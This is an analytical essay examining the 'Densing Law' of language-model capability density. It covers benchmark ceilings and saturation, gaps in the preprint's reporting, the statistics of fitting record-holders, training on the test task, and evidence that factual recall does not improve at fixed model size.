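A score of 0.94 has no effective size because it requires a loss of 0.077, which is below the data term. No reference model trained on one trillion tokens could reach that loss, however large. The formula still gives a positive number, because it raises a negative number to the power −4, but the result is meaningless. The highest score with an effective size in this example is just over 0.937, which is below the sigmoid's ceiling of 0.95.

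With an error of the size that Krajewski and colleagues found, 4.7 points, a predicted score around 0.75 could correspond to an effective size anywhere from 9.8B to 23.5B parameters.

### What happens near the ceiling

Raising the score from 0.70 to 0.71 increases the effective size by 8%, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.91 more than doubles the effective size. The sigmoid is flatter near its ceiling, so each extra point requires a larger drop in loss, and the loss curve also flattens as it approaches the data term. DeepSeek treats base models within 0.3 points of each other as level, but at a score of 0.90 that gap changes the effective size by about a fifth.

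The effective size also depends on where the ceiling is. Lowering the ceiling from 0.95 to 0.90 in the example raises the effective size from 9.6B to 12.5B for a score of 0.70, and from 55B to 246B for a score of 0.85. But small models' scores provide little information about where the ceiling is. For example, *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) compares Mellum 2 with four other models, some of them 7B models, and all five score only 10 to 28 on MATH.

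Recent large base models are much closer to the top on some of the five benchmarks. The table sets those five smaller models beside DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion total parameters, and the 80B Hunyuan-A13B, whose scores come from *Hunyuan-A13B Technical Report* (2026):

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Hunyuan-A13B | Mellum 2 and four others |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 90.1 | 88.2 | – |
| BBH | 87.5 | 87.6 | – |
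| MATH | 64.5 | 72.4 | 10.0–27.7 |
| HumanEval | 76.8 | – | 41.5–57.3 |
| MBPP | – | 83.9 | 50.6–67.0 |

MMLU and BBH look close to saturated. HumanEval leaves more room for higher scores, since the best of seven base models in *No Second Run* (2026) reaches 78.8. MATH leaves room only because these are base models. Models tuned to reason at length score 94 to 96 on MATH in the Hunyuan report, so it would be of little use for measuring the density of reasoning models.

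BBH already fails to separate models that differ on other benchmarks. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that three DeepSeek base models with 284 billion, 552 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters score between 86.1 and 87.5 on it. They score only 25.4 to 29.8 on BBEH, a harder successor, so they still have much to learn. Because their BBH scores are so close, the densities calculated from them depend mainly on the models' sizes and on how much the conversion from score to effective parameters, which is steep near the ceiling, magnifies a one-point gap.

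A benchmark is saturated when the best models' scores are too close to the top to tell them apart. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, found signs of this in nearly half of 60 widely used benchmarks, according to *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026). The latter work also offers a partial remedy. Its researchers had a language model compare pairs of correct solutions to easy problems, then used the verdicts to predict how well the solvers would do on harder ones. The prediction error was about a fifth that of a baseline using only scores, but the method did poorly on the first reasoning models. The density formula has no obvious place for such judgments, because it accepts only a score.

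Xiao and colleagues anticipated the ceiling problem in 2024, writing that models would soon do well enough on existing datasets and that researchers must keep updating the ones they use to measure density. They also planned to switch to newly built test sets because some developers over-optimise for the familiar ones.

Replacing a benchmark takes more than new questions. Researchers would also need new written solutions, new losses for the reference models and a new score curve. They would have to retest the older models too, because a density of 3 on the old benchmarks may not equal a density of 3 on the new ones.

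### Details missing from the preprint

The preprint has no appendix, and its text doesn't give the fitted values of the eight constants in the two curves. Without them, a reader can't calculate a model's density from its score or see how close that score is to the fitted ceiling.

Xiao and colleagues write that their two-step method fits well on three downstream tasks, but they calculate density from five benchmarks. They don't name the three tasks or explain the difference, and counting the two programming benchmarks as one task would still leave four.

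The Densing Law paper also does not explain how it combines five scores into one density. It could average the scores and convert the result once, or convert each score and average the densities. Suppose the 8B model in the example scored 0.70 on one benchmark and 0.90 on another, and the same score curve applied to both. Its average score of 0.80 gives a density of 3.0, but the average of its two densities is about 20. The geometric mean of the two densities, which is less sensitive to one very large value, is 6.8.

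## What the measurements showed and how far they hold

Xiao and colleagues measured 29 open base models, starting with Llama-1, because most earlier open models get no meaningful score on the five benchmarks. The sample covers the Llama, Falcon, MPT, Phi, Mistral, StableLM, TinyLlama and MiniCPM families, and the results also include Google's Gemma-2. Tuned models would have been hard to grade because of concerns about instruction data and human annotation, and because nobody had settled how their performance scales with size. The researchers preferred scores reported by the models' developers, who could choose prompts that suited their models.

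### From below 0.1 to about 3

Llama-1 has a density below 0.1, while Gemma-2-9B and MiniCPM-3-4B, both from 2024, reach about 3.

The amount of training text can't explain Llama-1's low density, because Llama-1 was trained on up to 1.4 trillion tokens, at least as many as the calculation assumes for the reference model. If the fitted curves are right, the reference model would match Llama-1's performance with less than a tenth of the parameters and no more training text. The remaining possible explanations are that the reference model has better data, a better architecture, or training data more similar to the tests, or that the extrapolated curve is wrong.

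Llama-3.1-405B was one of the best open models of its time but doesn't have the highest density, which the researchers attribute to incomplete training. The measure is also very imprecise at that size, because scores are close to the ceiling. With the invented curves from the previous section, a 405B model that scored 0.904 would have a density of 1, and one that scored 0.916 would have a density of 3.

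The preprint also compares five compressed models with their originals. Developers make such models by pruning (removing parts of a trained network), by distillation (training a small model to imitate a larger one), or by both:

| Compressed model | Original | Density compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B | Lower |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Lower |
| Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Lower |
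| Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-27B | Lower |
| Gemma-2-9B | Gemma-2-27B | Higher |

This surprised Xiao and colleagues, who had expected pruning to remove the least useful neurons and so raise density. They suggest the small models didn't get enough training. But the fixed token budget could produce the same pattern by itself, since training far beyond one trillion tokens raises a large model's density more than a small one's. A small model could therefore have a lower density than the larger model it was made from, even if its developers trained it equally well.

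MiniCPM-3-4B's top ranking calls for some caution because the researchers built the MiniCPM series themselves and took the reference models' training corpus and score curve from it. This doesn't clearly favour MiniCPM, since reference models trained on good data make the measured densities lower. Google's Gemma-2-9B reaches about the same density. Still, the researchers had an interest in the result and made all the choices behind it, so repeating the measurement with an independent set of reference models would be a valuable check.

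### A line through the record-holders

To measure growth, Xiao and colleagues took the highest density reached by each date and fitted a straight line to its logarithm:

$$\ln(\rho_{\max}) = At + B$$

Here $t$ is the number of days since Llama-1's release, $B$ sets the starting level and $A$ is the growth rate. The density doubles every $\ln 2 / A$ days. The published figures differ slightly:

| Where the figures appear | Models | $A$ | $R^2$ | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
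|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint, highlights | 29 | about 0.007 | about 0.93 | 3.3 months | 12-fold |
| Preprint, main text | 29 | about 0.0073 | 0.912 | 95 days | 14-fold |
| Tsinghua's announcement of the journal version | 51 | – | – | 3.5 months | 11-fold |

$R^2$ is the share of the variation that the line accounts for, with 1 a perfect fit. Rounding could explain the two values of $A$, but not the two values of $R^2$, so the preprint probably mixes results from two fits. Its forecast for chips also suggests this. The researchers combine the growth in density with a doubling of computing power per dollar every 2.1 years, and conclude that the effective size of the largest model a chip of fixed price can run doubles every 88 days. That result requires a density doubling time of about 99 days, whereas a doubling time of 95 days would give 85 days.

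These differences are small. Tsinghua University's later figure of 3.5 months, for models released between February 2023 and April 2025, is also close to the original estimate. The choice of benchmarks and reference models matters more. According to a footnote in the preprint, the growth rate depends on both. If the reference exponent were 0.30 rather than 0.25, for example, the same improvements in loss would give a doubling time of 114 days instead of 95.

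The high $R^2$ is weaker evidence of steady exponential growth than it looks. A record can only rise, so a line through a series of records always slopes upwards and usually fits well. Suppose five records come at equal intervals, and the logarithm of density rises by 0.2, 1.4, 1.2 and 0.2 between them. A straight line through them has an $R^2$ of 0.94, even though growth in the middle is six or seven times as fast as at either end.

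Fitting only the record-holders tracks the best density available, which is what someone choosing a model wants to know, but the typical new model may improve at a different rate. The record also tends to rise as developers release more models, even if they aren't getting better at making them. For example, if log densities followed an unchanging normal distribution with a standard deviation of one doubling, the best of 30 models would typically be about 1.8 times as dense as the best of the first five. That is less than one doubling, while the rise from 0.1 to 3 is almost five, so a growing sample can't explain most of the trend.

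A model is also more likely to set a record if its score happens to be too high, so a line fitted only to the record-setting models tends to include these errors. Fitting all the models would average out some of them.

Xiao and colleagues also fitted separate lines for models released before and after ChatGPT, which came out in late 2022, using only MMLU. Density's growth rate rose from 0.0048 to 0.0073 a day, which shortened the doubling time from 144 days to 95. They suggest that investment and the spread of good small open models caused the acceleration, but they don't test either explanation.

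The Densing Law paper also cites falling prices as support. Access to a model at least as good as GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens in December 2022 and $0.075 in August 2024, a 267-fold fall. Equal performance became much cheaper, but the paper notes that prices also depend on the systems that run the models, so the fall doesn't measure density.

### Practice for the test

A base model's score can rise because its developers prepared it for the benchmark. Xiao and colleagues write that many developers now add fine-tuning data during pre-training, which can contaminate the tests. The researchers acknowledge that they have not solved the resulting errors in density.

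Contamination strictly means that test questions appear in the training data. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) studies a broader and more legitimate practice called training on the test task. For example, a developer might add question-and-answer templates to the training data, or choose the data mixture that gives the best benchmark results, without using the test questions.

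Researchers compared 56 base models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on MMLU and GSM8K, a set of math word problems. At equal training compute, models from after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher than older ones on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. They then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and 600,000 math examples for GSM8K. Both gaps shrank to half a point, which is not statistically significant.

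Two further experiments by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues make their explanation convincing. In the first, they gave the practice material only to a group of older models, which then outscored the versions that hadn't received it by about as much as the newer models had. In the second, they changed the format of MMLU so that a model had to assign the highest probability to the text of the right answer instead of choosing among listed options. The newer models' lead almost disappeared, so their better scores came mostly from skill at multiple choice and not from knowing more.

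In the previous section's invented example, raising an 8B model's MMLU score from 0.70 to 0.77 increases its effective size from 9.6B to 17.4B. Its density almost doubles, which equals roughly three months of progress at the fitted rate. An error of this size would be serious in a comparison between two models, but it is much too small to account for the whole trend. The MMLU result might also explain some of the acceleration after ChatGPT, since newer models had more practice with the format.

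### Progress at equal training compute

The finding by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues doesn't contradict the Densing Law, because they hold training compute constant, while density compares models by parameter count. Developers can raise density at constant compute by training a smaller model on more text, as with Chinchilla.

One of their own examples shows how far this can go. Llama 3 8B performs about as well as Llama 2 70B, and the two took similar amounts of training compute. The newer model is therefore almost nine times as dense, whatever the reference curve. Meta released it nine months after the older one, so density doubled every 2.9 months or so, slightly faster than the Densing Law predicts. (Llama 2 70B wasn't necessarily a record-holder, so this isn't a direct test of the fitted line.)

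It would be hard to keep up that pace just by training smaller models on more text. At constant compute, halving a model's size means doubling its training tokens, so doubling density every 3.3 months would require about 12 times as much text each year, even if the extra text never became less useful.

In a much larger study, *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) examined what models can achieve with a given amount of compute. They collected scores for about 5,000 open models and evaluated about 2,400 more. For each benchmark, they estimated a performance boundary, the score that only the top 2% of models exceed at a given level of pre-training compute. They fitted the boundary to models from one period and checked whether it still held for models from the next.

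On four of six benchmarks, including BBH, the share of newer models below the boundary stayed within two points of the expected 98%. The boundary for the hardest MATH problems kept advancing, mostly among models trained with a lot of compute. Two points is a looser standard than it sounds, because a share of 96% would mean twice as many models as expected had beaten the boundary. The test periods were also only three months long, but the old boundaries mostly held for the newly evaluated models too, some from as late as March 2026. MATH was again the main exception.

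Zhang and colleagues also estimated what the best 13B models could score at the start and end of the period their data covers. This is closer to measuring density because it fixes the number of parameters and lets training compute vary. The estimated score rises from 0.03 to 0.94 on the hardest MATH problems, but only from 0.15 to 0.52 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Their sample consists of tuned models, and they found that base models score much lower than tuned ones on MATH but only slightly lower on MMLU-Pro. Some of the gain on MATH therefore probably comes from tuning, which the density measure excludes.

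The Densing Law paper also checks for contamination by comparing scores on MATH-500, a selection of MATH problems, with scores on AIME, a 2025 mathematics competition. Models released after the competition could have trained on its problems, yet their AIME scores weren't significantly higher than their MATH-500 scores would predict. This is weak evidence against contamination of AIME, but the comparison can't show whether MATH itself was contaminated, because every model in it came out after MATH-500.

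### Obscure facts

If progress varies this much between benchmarks, density may hardly grow at all on some of them. Li argues that this is true of benchmarks that test obscure facts. A model can learn to reason more efficiently, but it can't deduce the year a little-known museum opened, so it has to store that fact. Li cites studies estimating that a network can store roughly two to four bits of factual knowledge per parameter.

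Li's benchmark originally had 1,400 questions in seven levels of obscurity, and the latest version of the paper scores models on the 1,311 that passed a check for ambiguity. To test for progress over time, Li took 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026 and fitted

$$\text{accuracy} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log_{10} N + \beta_2 \cdot \text{months}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters in billions. The coefficient $\beta_2$ measures how much accuracy improves each month among models of the same size.

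The Densing Law implies a value for $\beta_2$:

1. Without the time term, Li finds that $\beta_1$ is 0.149, so ten times as many parameters add 14.9 percentage points.
2. Doubling the parameters adds $0.149 \times \log_{10} 2$, or about 4.5 points.
3. If density doubles every 3.5 months, a new model should perform like one twice its size from 3.5 months earlier, and so gain those 4.5 points.
4. Dividing by 3.5 gives about 1.3 points a month, or 0.0129 in Li's calculation.

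The measured coefficient was 0.0013, a tenth of the prediction, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.0004 to 0.0033. Even at the top of that interval, density would double only about every 14 months.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because the Densing Law describes record-holders while Li's regression describes the average model. But the gap between the best models and the average would have to widen enormously for the average to stay almost flat while the record density doubles every 3.5 months.

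Li ran similar regressions on scores that developers had published for other benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Models | Monthly gain at fixed size (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10 | 0.03 |
| MMLU | 30 | 0.58 |
| MMLU-Pro | 25 | 0.82 |
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) | 30 | 1.99 |

The samples are small, especially for SimpleQA, but the pattern fits Li's argument that reasoning improves at a fixed model size but factual recall doesn't. Familiarity with multiple-choice questions could explain some of the gain on MMLU.

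Benjamin Sturgeon and Lawrence Chan re-analysed the first version of Li's paper in a 2026 blog post, *Sanity-checking "Incompressible Knowledge Probes"*. They found that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers, and that the code raised negative scores to zero although the paper said it didn't. Correcting both problems cut the estimated size of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion.

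The trend remained flat, however. In the first version, the coefficient was −0.0010 for 96 models. Sturgeon and Chan controlled for developer and model family, removed models that reason before answering, removed the open models Li had used to set the difficulty levels, and tried both ways of handling negative scores. The coefficient always stayed within 0.004 of zero, far below the 0.0117 that the law predicted at the time.

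They still reject Li's claim to have falsified the Densing Law, because they think the law was never meant to cover factual recall, and models of a given size have improved on benchmarks such as MMLU and HumanEval. They seem right about the measured trend, which concerns five particular benchmarks. But Xiao and colleagues include MMLU specifically as a test of knowledge, and they state the law for "capability density" without excluding facts. Li's result is good evidence against reading the law to include factual recall. Someone who needs a model to recall obscure facts shouldn't expect one half the size to do as well three months later.

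Sturgeon and Chan also call the Densing Law paper "very suspect". They object that its reference models are tiny and made in-house, that it ignores obvious confounding factors, and that it uses statistical tricks to make the result look more significant. They don't name the factors or the tricks, though they offered to explain in a later post. The first objection is well founded, because the paper extrapolates its reference curve far beyond those small models. The last may refer to the line fitted to the record-holding models. Its high $R^2$ makes growth look steadier than the data can establish.

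They also ask why the law uses parameters rather than compute, since it might only reflect developers using more and more compute to train small models. This is their most substantial objection, because density in the Llama comparison rose almost ninefold with about the same training compute. The smaller model is still much cheaper to run, so its users do benefit, but the gain isn't evidence that Meta had found a more efficient way to train.
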